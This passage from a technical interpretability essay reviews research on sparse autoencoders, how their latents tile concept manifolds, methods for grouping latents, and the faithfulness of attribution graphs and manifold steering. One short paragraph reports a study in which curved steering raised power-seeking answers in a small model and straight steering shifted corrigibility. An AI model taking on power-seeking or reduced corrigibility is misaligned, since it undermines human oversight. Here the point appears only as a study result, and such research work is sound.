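Errors in grouping latents carry over into the merged graph. Suppose a method for grouping the eight latents on the circle misses L45. At 30°, the merged node would then contain only L0 and show an angle of 0° at about a third of the true intensity. Gurnee and colleagues had labels for the character count to guard against such errors, but for most variables researchers would have to find the group from the dictionary itself.

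### What it means to capture a manifold

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) define the problem precisely by treating an activation as a sum of a few parts, each a point on one manifold. They don't claim that real models fit this description exactly. The description is similar to the revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues.

A dictionary captures a manifold if one fixed set of latents $S^*$, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, reconstructs every point $x$ on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

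$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $z_i(x)$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. A circle would need two such latents, and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku would need six.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that $k$ latents capture a manifold if they span its subspace exactly, the absolute cosine similarity between any two latents in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$, and the dictionary's reconstruction error is small. Those $k$ latents alone then reproduce the manifold with an error of similar size.

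These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on similarity is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a six-dimensional subspace, while neighbouring latents in the eight-latent example have a similarity of 0.71. The proof also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing activations and allows them to be negative. Ordinary latents cannot have negative activations, so a circle needs more than two of them, and adding two pointing the opposite way would break the similarity condition. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible in principle, but gives little reason to expect it from a trained dictionary.

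Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways in which a dictionary can tile a manifold instead of capturing it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and activity passes from one latent to the next along it. In dilution, several redundant latents cover every stretch, and the set of active latents changes gradually. The number of latents is then often ten times the dimension of the subspace.

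### Dilution in practice

To see when each regime occurs, the researchers built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each sample was the sum of points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained dictionaries of 512 latents on these samples and varied how many were active per sample from 3 to 25.

Unrelated manifolds shared latents when the fewest latents were active. Compact groups of latents came closest to reproducing single manifolds at about four active latents, and the dictionaries showed dilution with many more. Even the best setting cannot have captured every shape exactly, because it allows only one latent per active manifold and the manifolds average 2.6 dimensions.

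The researchers also trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and looked for nine variables, including colour, temperature, age and year. For each variable, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the manifold the group explained. This amount levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the subspace. They conclude that current sparse autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

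The latents for years also show that members of a group can have different activation patterns. Some were active on years with a particular last digit, and so once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A search for latents with one smooth peak, like those for Haiku's character count, would miss the periodic ones.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the dictionaries using optimal transport, which finds the best match between two sets of latents. The match was weak for decoder directions and for activations on random text, but strong for activations on points from a particular manifold. So the manifold may be more reproducible than any single latent, provided that someone can identify the latents that represent it.

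### Grouping by direction

The simplest grouping method uses only the decoder directions. Engels and colleagues link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a group. They also use spectral clustering, which does not need a fixed threshold.

This method found the circles of weekdays, months and years in GPT-2. It also found a weekday plane in Mistral 7B. Intervening at layer 8 to move the weekday within this plane changed the model's answer almost as much as using a plane fitted directly to labelled prompts. When the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier, the plane from the latents still changed the answer, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

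Picking out the interesting groups is less reliable. When Engels and colleagues combined their two measures of irreducibility in a different way, the weekday circle rose from 9th to 8th of the 1,000 groups, but the month circle fell from 28th to 105th.

The grouping step can also fail, as the circle example shows. With eight latents and a threshold of 0.5, each latent links to its two neighbours, which connects all eight even though L0 and L180 point in opposite directions. With a threshold of 0.8, every latent ends up alone. With four latents at right angles, neighbours have a similarity of zero, so no positive threshold can link them. The method therefore needs fairly closely spaced latents, and the right threshold depends on the spacing. Similarity is also not enough to determine whether two nearby latents represent neighbouring values of one variable or two related concepts.

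Bhalla and colleagues compared decoder similarity with four measures based on latents' activity. They took the top three latents for each of three variables in Llama (colour, weekday and temperature) and checked whether each measure grouped them correctly. Neither decoder similarity nor the correlation between activation strengths separated the variables. The most successful measures were the probability that one latent is active when another is, and the couplings of an Ising model.

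This test used only nine latents, and the way they were selected may have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. The selection procedure subtracts whatever the chosen latents already explain before picking the next one, which favours latents that point in different directions.

### Grouping by which latents are active together

Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms push each other to align or to oppose. Bhalla and colleagues apply it to latents by setting $s_i$ to 1 when latent $i$ is active and to −1 when it is not, and then fitting

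$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. Given the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero exactly when they are independent. This helps separate a direct relationship from one that arises only because both latents depend on a third.

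The method then looks for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign. Ignoring the sign matters for a tiled curve, because latents for distant values exclude each other even though they represent the same variable. Finally, the method checks whether each group's activity lies mostly in a few dimensions, as it should for a manifold.

The signs of the couplings within a group indicate its regime: nearly all are positive in capture, nearly all are negative in shattering, and they are mixed in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues score a group as the number of positive pairs minus the number of negative pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If neighbours on the eight-latent circle have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones, the score is (8 − 20)/28, or −0.43. With the same pattern, ten latents in a row, like those for Haiku's count, would score (9 − 36)/45, or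 −0.6. The definition gives no cutoff between shattering and dilution, so it leaves open which of the two these tilings are.

In the artificial data, the couplings formed clean groups when about 8 to 16 latents were active per sample. This range fits the number of dimensions to be described, since four manifolds have on average 10 or 11 dimensions in total. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Llama, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate groups. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how many manifolds the method missed.

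Mutual exclusion is hard to detect among rare latents. If two unrelated latents are each active on 0.25% of tokens, they should be active together about six times in a million tokens. Two latents that exclude each other would never be active together, but in a sample of that size, neither would about one in 500 unrelated pairs, by chance. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. Using more text reduces this problem, as does choosing text that contains the variable, though that requires some idea of what the variable is. The 10-million-latent dictionaries used for attribution graphs have about 50 trillion pairs, so researchers would need to narrow the search first.

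### Latents that serve several manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "possible but unreliable", mainly because some latents respond to more than one variable. Such a latent links two groups that should be separate. A method that puts every latent in exactly one group must sometimes assign it to the wrong manifold.

In Gemma 2 2B, Bassi and Tomar found four latents that were among the 20 most informative for several of their tasks, which included bracket depth, code indentation and table position. All four responded mainly to the value zero, so they seem to represent the start of any kind of structure. There is a related ambiguity in Haiku, where the count latent that is most active on nearly full lines could belong with the character count or with the number of characters remaining.

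Variables that tend to occur together cause further errors. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) measured this with 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds. It compared single latents, two ways of grouping latents after training, and a dictionary trained with multidimensional blocks. The table shows the average $R^2$ between each feature's true contribution and its reconstruction.

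| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grouping with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Grouping by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned in training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping helped a great deal when features were independent, but one method lost most of its advantage when they were correlated. Partial correlation lost less of its advantage, probably because it also accounts for the influence of other latents. Blocks did best on both datasets, but the test favored them because it provided two blocks per feature and made each block wide enough for the largest manifold. This supports learning groups during training, as SASA does, but we can't tell from artificial data how large the advantage would be in a language model.

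### Checking a group without labels

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether groups of latents contain more information than their members. Levinson sorted 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B into groups whose decoder directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, then looked for groups whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Each corner could represent one possibility, such as first, second or third person, and points in between could represent uncertainty.

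A set of latents can fill a triangle just by covering different parts of it, which Levinson calls a "tiling artifact". The main test therefore checked whether position in the triangle predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than the best single latent did. In five of 13 promising groups, position predicted better on samples near the corners or in the interior, and in two it did so on both. None of the three randomly assembled groups passed.

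The random groups make this more convincing than a list of interpretable examples. But a position in a triangle has two free coordinates and a single latent has one, so the best pair of latents would be a stricter comparison. The test also measures something slightly different from what matters for merging. On a tiled curve, the position can predict the output better than any one latent, and a merged node would still be useful.

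### Whether larger dictionaries tile more finely

Even a good grouping method would be hard to use if every larger dictionary cut the same manifold into more pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how this could happen. They treat training as the problem of dividing $N$ latents among features to minimise

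$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. A one-dimensional feature gains nothing from a second latent, but a manifold may keep improving a little with each new one. Suppose that a manifold is active on 10% of tokens and another latent would lower its loss by 0.001. That saves 0.0001 per token on average, as much as removing a loss of 1 from a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. The dictionary would therefore refine the manifold before learning any feature rarer than that.

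The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on each feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about six times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million latents that the dictionary found only 3 million features.

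Nobody knows the real values, but Michaud and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by training small dictionaries on artificial shapes. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature had different intensities, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, and the dictionaries learned ordinary axes instead of a tiling. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the worry.

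This result is consistent with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that extra directions lower the loss, because they choose the best activations separately for each input, while a real encoder applies one fixed threshold. A latent that is active within 45 degrees of its direction at intensity 1 would be active within 69 degrees at intensity 2 and never active at intensity 0.5. These changes make it hard to divide a manifold into stable angular ranges. Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest activations, which Michaud and colleagues did not test, may not have this limitation, because doubling an input doubles every latent's response and leaves their order unchanged.

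Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that some splitting is unavoidable when too few latents can be active at once. If a feature of size $t$ fills a region of a $d$-dimensional subspace and at most $k$ latents may be active, with $k$ smaller than $d$, then reconstructing it to within $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ is a constant. For six dimensions and two active latents, halving the error quadruples this minimum. A thin curve such as the character count needs far fewer latents because it doesn't fill a region of its subspace.

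Splitting also has an upper limit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with at most one latent per data point. Points on the same ray from the dictionary's bias can share a latent, and points close to the bias need none. The limit is therefore low for a one-dimensional feature, whose values all lie on one ray, but could be very high for a smooth surface.

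Gurnee and colleagues respond to this worry by noting that the count latents had similar ranges across their crosscoders of different sizes. The decoder directions were also fairly consistent, including their pattern of ringing. Although they found some splitting by line width, they conclude that runaway tiling doesn't occur in this setting.

This is the best evidence from a large model, but it concerns a single curve, and the start of the line may fix where the latents fall along it. A continuous circle, such as hue, has no starting point, so different dictionaries might place their latents at different angles.

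Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of very fine tiling in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Few latents had a neighbour that pointed in almost the same direction. In one dictionary, whenever a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour was permanently inactive. These results make it unlikely that the dictionaries devote thousands of latents to a circle. They are weaker evidence about surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes, where even thousands of latents can be far apart. The check would also miss a circle split into fewer than about 26 evenly spaced latents, because their similarity would be below 0.97.

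### Counting in other models

Character counting has appeared in several open models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place. It then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer and measured how much of the variation in the average activations lay in three directions.

| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe $R^2$ | Variance in three directions |
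|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Models other than Haiku therefore also represent position compactly, but this doesn't guarantee good line breaking. The two Pythia models had similar probe results, yet the larger one placed newlines correctly almost twice as often. Size alone doesn't explain how well a model breaks lines either, since the largest GPT-2 did much worse than the far smaller Pythia 410M.

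The curves also differ from Haiku's. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, and never in the first two layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character line length. Testing several line widths would show whether the models always use this curve or adapt it to the text. Separating the character count from the token count would also help, because both rise together along a line.

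### Less orderly variables

Bassi and Tomar tested whether the pattern extends to other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. The table shows how many directions it took to explain 90% of the variation among the average activations. The last column gives the number of latents, out of the 20 that varied most, whose highest average activation was more than three times their mean. Qwen3 4B had no public dictionary.

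| Variable | Directions needed | Latents with a strong peak (Gemma 2 2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 |
| Code indentation | 2–3 | 7, 8 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8, 10 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 | 12, 10 |

For table columns, as for bracket depth, a single direction captured more than 90% of the variation. Bassi and Tomar describe both as one-dimensional manifolds like the character count, but this result suggests that they are closer to straight lines than to Haiku's rippled curve.

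Bracket depth is also a doubtful success, because the model may mainly be separating text outside brackets from text inside them. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 differed from them. Probes for the exact depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53–57% accurate on new data.

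Bassi and Tomar suggest that manifolds are cleanest when a token's identity determines the variable, and less orderly when the model has to combine information from several positions or extract meaning. This explanation fits their results only loosely, since bracket depth depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. Haiku's character count is a clearer exception, because it depends on every token since the last newline and still forms an orderly curve.

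Orderly latents may not be necessary for finding the right subspace. Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's component in the top three directions with the same component from a token that had a different value. Accuracy fell by 26 to 83 percentage points for brackets, indentation, rows and columns, while changing three random directions lowered it by at most one point. Probes for order of magnitude also did much worse after the change, even though the latents for order of magnitude were disorderly.

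*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that ordered concepts in a pretrained language model each occupied their own subspace instead of sharing a general direction for order. The order was clearest for adjectives of size. Separate subspaces would make it easier to group latents by variable, but latents such as Gemma's zero detectors could still connect the subspaces.

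### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use dozens of variables with known values, including some that form circles or surfaces and some that often occur together. Researchers would run the grouping method on unlabelled text only, then use the labels to count missing and wrongly included latents. They would repeat this with dictionaries of several sizes and random seeds. The individual latents could differ between dictionaries, but a reliable method should recover the same positions on each manifold.

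The test should also use transcoders and crosscoders. The automatic methods above grouped sparse autoencoder latents, while attribution graphs use dictionaries with different inputs, outputs and training objectives. Haiku's count latents came from a crosscoder, but the researchers found them with labels.

Finally, the groups should be compared with random groups of the same size and with the best few individual latents, on text not used to form the groups. If a group's position predicts the model's output as well as all its latents do when kept separate, merging them loses little. If the separate latents predict better, merging has discarded information the model may use.

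## Which description predicts what happens when the model is altered

Two descriptions of a model can predict the same normal behavior but differ on how the model produces it. For example, the lookup table and the rotation for adding two days lead to different predictions only when someone changes the model's internal state. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to such changes as the original does. They measured this in three ways.

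### Switching latents off

The first test switched off each latent in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A latent's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the latent's activation did. The longer paths in a graph therefore contain information about the model.

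In the second test, the researchers switched off one latent and recorded how the activations of later latents in the graph changed. For these pairs of latents, the Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

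There are two reasons to discount this figure a little. First, influence scores have no sign, so the test compared only the sizes of effects, and on a tiled curve the signs determine which way the value moves. Second, the method itself produces some of the agreement. To alter a latent, the researchers compute the changed MLP outputs for a few layers, hold them fixed, and keep the attention weights at their original values. A direct edge measures the same linear effect under the same frozen attention, so the two are almost certain to agree, and the experiment mainly tests indirect effects.

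The third test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models at one token and compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with the replacement's response being about the right size but pointing about 37 degrees away from the original's, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

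The errors compound over further layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation steps are the cause, because the original model rescales a vector that has grown and the local replacement model does not.

Their case studies look more successful than these figures suggest, but the tests were less demanding. The researchers usually altered whole supernodes, checked only the direction of the effects, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. They also chose the strength of the alteration by trial. In the acronym graph, reversing the "say _A" supernode barely affected the output, and a clear effect appeared only at five times that strength. Such tests can show that a path exists, but not that the graph predicts how strong it is.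 And because the researchers mostly altered supernodes, some of the best-known evidence for latent-level graphs is evidence for descriptions that use groups of latents.

### Leaving the circle

These figures average over all kinds of latents. Latents that tile a curve have a further problem, because changing only one of them rarely corresponds to any change in the variable. The table shows this for the eight latents on a circle, starting at 30°. As before, the target latent responds to the vertical coordinate.

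| Intervention | Latents in use afterwards | Angle | Distance from the centre | Target's preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L0 (0.37), L45 (0.71) | 30° | 1 | 0.50 |
| Set L45 to zero | L0 (0.37) | 0° | 0.37 | 0 |
| Double L45 | L0 (0.37), L45 (1.41) | 36° | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Reverse L45 | L0 (0.37), L45 (−0.71) | 255° | 0.52 | −0.50 |
| Move to 60° | L45 (0.71), L90 (0.37) | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
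| Move to 100° | L90 (0.81), L135 (0.25) | 100° | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing L45 alone moves the point off the circle. Doubling it moves the angle only 6 degrees towards 45° but increases the distance from the centre by 69%. Reversing its sign gives an angle of 255°, which is unrelated to either active latent.

The 30° graph still predicts the target correctly in these three cases, because the target takes a linear combination of the coordinates. Other parts of a real model are not linear, and they would receive a vector unlike any that normal text produces. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering a model through single latents is often ineffective or brittle. This explanation of earlier results is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

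The model could make the move to 60° by itself. This move switches L0 off, switches L90 on and leaves L45 unchanged. The 30° graph has no node for L90, so it predicts that the target stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.87. After a move to 100°, neither of the original latents is active, so the graph predicts that the target falls to zero, when the correct value is 0.98.

The dictionary does contain the missing information, since L90's virtual weight into the target is 1 whether or not L90 is active. The graph omits this information because it shows only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" latents, which are inactive when the model recognises a name. They found these latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at every latent active on either one. Combining the graphs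 for several angles would solve the problem for the circle too, but this requires knowing which variable to vary.

Altering the whole group can also fail. Reversing both L0 and L45 gives a point on the circle, at 210°, but only because the circle is centred on the origin. The earlier five-dimensional code for a rippled curve has a constant first coordinate, so reversing the whole code always gives a point off the curve.

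### Selecting the active latents again

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often interventions switch other latents on or off. It uses pairs of sparse autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Pythia, a family of small language models. Most of these autoencoders use a TopK rule, scoring every latent and keeping only the $k$ highest. The main pair keeps 16 of 32,768 latents.

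Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair. When this happened, the latents that switched on or off accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Their share is this large because a latent that switches on jumps from zero to about the cutoff, even if its score barely changes.

An ordinary attribution graph misses these jumps because it keeps the original set of active latents. Li's "margin graph" uses the same derivatives but applies the selection rule again. If $p$ is the list of scores before the intervention and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted change, the predicted activations are

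$$\hat z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\right)$$

For example, suppose latents L0, L45 and L90 have directions at 0°, 45° and 90° on the circle, each latent's score is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the point, and the rule keeps the two highest scores. At 30°, the latents score 0.87, 0.97 and 0.50, so L90 stays off. Moving the point to 60° swaps the scores of L0 and L90. The ordinary graph lowers L0 to 0.50 and leaves L90 at zero, while reapplying the rule at 60° correctly turns L0 off and L90 on.

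When one latent was switched off on the main pair, selecting latents again reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li proves that the method is exact if the layer responds linearly to the intervention. Most of the improvement came from letting latents compete again. Over three strengths of intervention, a version that compared the new scores with the old cutoff had an error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

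The size of the problem depends on the selection rule. For autoencoders that use ReLU, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, and selecting latents again reduced it to 0.022. ReLU activations rise smoothly from zero, so a latent that switches on starts with a small activation. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, under which a latent's activation jumps when it crosses its threshold, but the latent doesn't have to rank above others to be active. Li did not measure this case, so it isn't clear how much selecting again would improve published attribution graphs.

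Better predictions of the latents also did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's predictions of the change in the model's preference between verb forms were off by an average of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

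So the more accurate list of latents did worse than no prediction, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation imperfectly. The latents that switched on or off added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, and a shift in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Li's patch kept the old error, so the excess remained. Local replacement models also hold their error terms fixed and could have the same weakness.

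The margin graph is also a poor guide to large changes. When Li turned off all 16 active latents in the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary graph's 0.631. The study did not distinguish latents that tile a curve from other latents, so some of the switches may be moves along a curve and others may be near-ties that happened to go the other way.

### Steering along the curve

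Researchers can avoid half-moved latents by replacing the activation with another point on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B by moving between the average activations for different values of a concept. The output changed smoothly on tasks such as naming a colour from its hex code or describing a temperature in words. They show this in plots but don't report a score.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report measurements on the same model in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked it questions such as "What is four months after January?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They then defined two paths between any two answers, a smooth curve through the averages and a straight line. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each path, one at a time.

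They also fitted a curve to the output probabilities that the model produces without intervention. They used this curve to score each path by how far its outputs were from natural ones, summed along the path.

| Task | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

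The curve did better than the straight line by a factor of 2.8 on average. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas along the straight line it often jumped between values that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". The jumps can be explained using a plain circle, on which Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day is clearly represented.

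The researchers then worked backwards from a path through natural outputs, searching for activations that would produce it without requiring them to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was similar for months and letters but weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. I find this more convincing than the first result because the search could have found activations off the curve. However, the search was limited to 32 of the 64 dimensions in which the researchers had fitted the curve.

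The method also works on a surface. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid in which each position was assigned an arbitrary word. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that direction and had little effect in the other direction.

The intervention at layer 28 is good evidence that later layers depend on position along the curve, but none of these results show how the model computes the answer. Feucht and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B add the months and place the answer on a circle before layer 28, so intervening there mostly changes an answer the model has already computed. The intervention is therefore not good evidence that earlier layers move the answer around the curve.

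Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar benefit on a different task. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which the model learns to imitate. Activations for different means lay on a curve. Moving in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 shifted the predictions but also spread them out far too widely, although the researchers had meant to leave the spread unchanged. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

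Results are more mixed for behaviours without an obvious scale. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared curved and straight steering on four such behaviours. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight method. The straight method did slightly better for corrigibility. These scores measure how much the behaviour changed, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs stayed.

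All these studies compare the curved path with a straight line between two points, but an attribution graph does not imply that a variable moves in a straight line. A graph that included the inactive neighbours could describe the same curved path. The three studies of known variables also come from overlapping teams at one company, Goodfire, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Several steps turned into one

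A graph can also lead to wrong predictions because the dictionary has rearranged the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose mechanism was known. The cross-layer transcoder turned a multi-step circuit into a sum of single steps. It still gave the right outputs, but its graph did not match the model's computation.

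The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. If a latent already has a decoder of length 1, adding a second decoder of length 1 for a later layer raises the total length only from 1 to 1.41, whereas adding a separate latent at the later layer would raise it to 2. When the early latent can supply both outputs, the penalty is therefore lower without the later one.

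Suppose a model rotates an angle by 45° in one layer and by another 45° in a later layer, so that 30° becomes 75° and then 120°. An early latent could contribute to both results through its two decoders. The graph would then show 120° coming directly from 30°. If a researcher changed the intermediate angle from 75° to 165°, the model would output 210°, but the graph would still predict 120°. A geometric description of those latents would make the same wrong prediction.

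The evidence from real language models is preliminary, as the paper says. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give very different explanations of the same behaviour, but nobody can tell which is right without knowing the true mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues noticed one such difference in their prompt about Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement.

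The perturbation tests do not clearly favour per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. Both responded in roughly the same direction. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error one layer after the change, but with the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster.

Researchers can also check a graph on a task they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that promote years later than the one given and suppress earlier ones.

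The transcoder found relevant latents, but they were less orderly than the neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only when the year was 11. Latents with such narrow ranges look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. Changing the starting year to 1750 would switch off the last two, and a graph for 1711 would not show what replaced them.

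This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't demonstrate a failure. Goodfire chose its latents from a single prompt, and combining many prompts might have produced a cleaner set. It also calculated each latent's direct effect on the output without intervening on the model. For some latents, the calculated effect did not match the texts that activated them most.

### Whether geometry has passed an equally hard test

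The geometric accounts have had some impressive successes, but the interventions used to test them are usually less demanding. They replace everything in a subspace, or nearly the whole activation, with values from another case. If the output changes as expected, the subspace contains the variable and later layers use it but, as in the linebreaking study, the result does not identify the map that those layers apply.

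An attribution graph makes many more testable claims than a geometric account does, because it gives a number for every edge. The 0.72 correlation and the 0.8 cosine similarity summarise how well many of these claims matched experimental results. No geometric account has a comparable figure for its intermediate steps. MOLT's closer match to the Jacobian of the original MLP is only a small step towards one.

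On the other hand, tests of attribution graphs leave out some of the steps that geometry explains best, and neither approach has been tested on the other's hardest cases. The attribution graph tests hold attention fixed, so they cannot show what happens when a changed character count makes a boundary head attend to a different position.

### A comparison on equal terms

A fair test would compare every description's predictions for the same interventions on one variable in one model. The character count is a good variable to use. The most complete explanation of it is for Haiku, but only Anthropic can work on that model. Gemma 2 9B is an open alternative that places most newlines correctly, although researchers would first have to find the heads that compare the count with the line width. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma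 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 processor.

Researchers would change the count at one token, let attention respond, and measure the change in the next layers, in the heads' attention to the last newline, and in the probability of a newline. They would predict each change in four ways:

- from the latents active before the intervention
- from the latents after selecting them again
- from a group node with a position and matrix edges
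- from the fitted curve and the rotations that act on it

In the earlier example of a head that responds most strongly when six characters remain, the rotation predicts that changing the count from 30 to 44 would raise the attention score from 0.88 to 1.00 on 50-character lines and from −0.62 to −0.17 on 100-character lines. The same offset has to predict the correct score at every line width.

The test should also include changes that move the activation off the curve, such as switching off a single latent. A description that covers only positions on the curve can't predict the effects of these changes, but one that uses single latents or group nodes with a vector can. Using only one kind of change would bias the test, because moves along the curve favour the geometric description and single-latent changes favour the graph.

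The researchers would have to choose the layers and strengths in advance, score both the size and the direction of each effect, and use counts that were not used to fit the curve or form the groups. They should also include the prediction that nothing changes, since it beat the margin graph in Li's test of behaviour.

They should also repeat the test with dictionaries from different training runs. Li translated graphs between such dictionaries and reconstructed 85% of a graph's squared size using all the other dictionary's latents, but only 47% using just the active ones. Most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. Predictions from single latents might therefore vary with the training run, even though the model's curve would stay the same. Group nodes could predict better than either single latents or the curve if their membership is reliable, because they cover points off the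 curve and depend less on which latents a dictionary learns.
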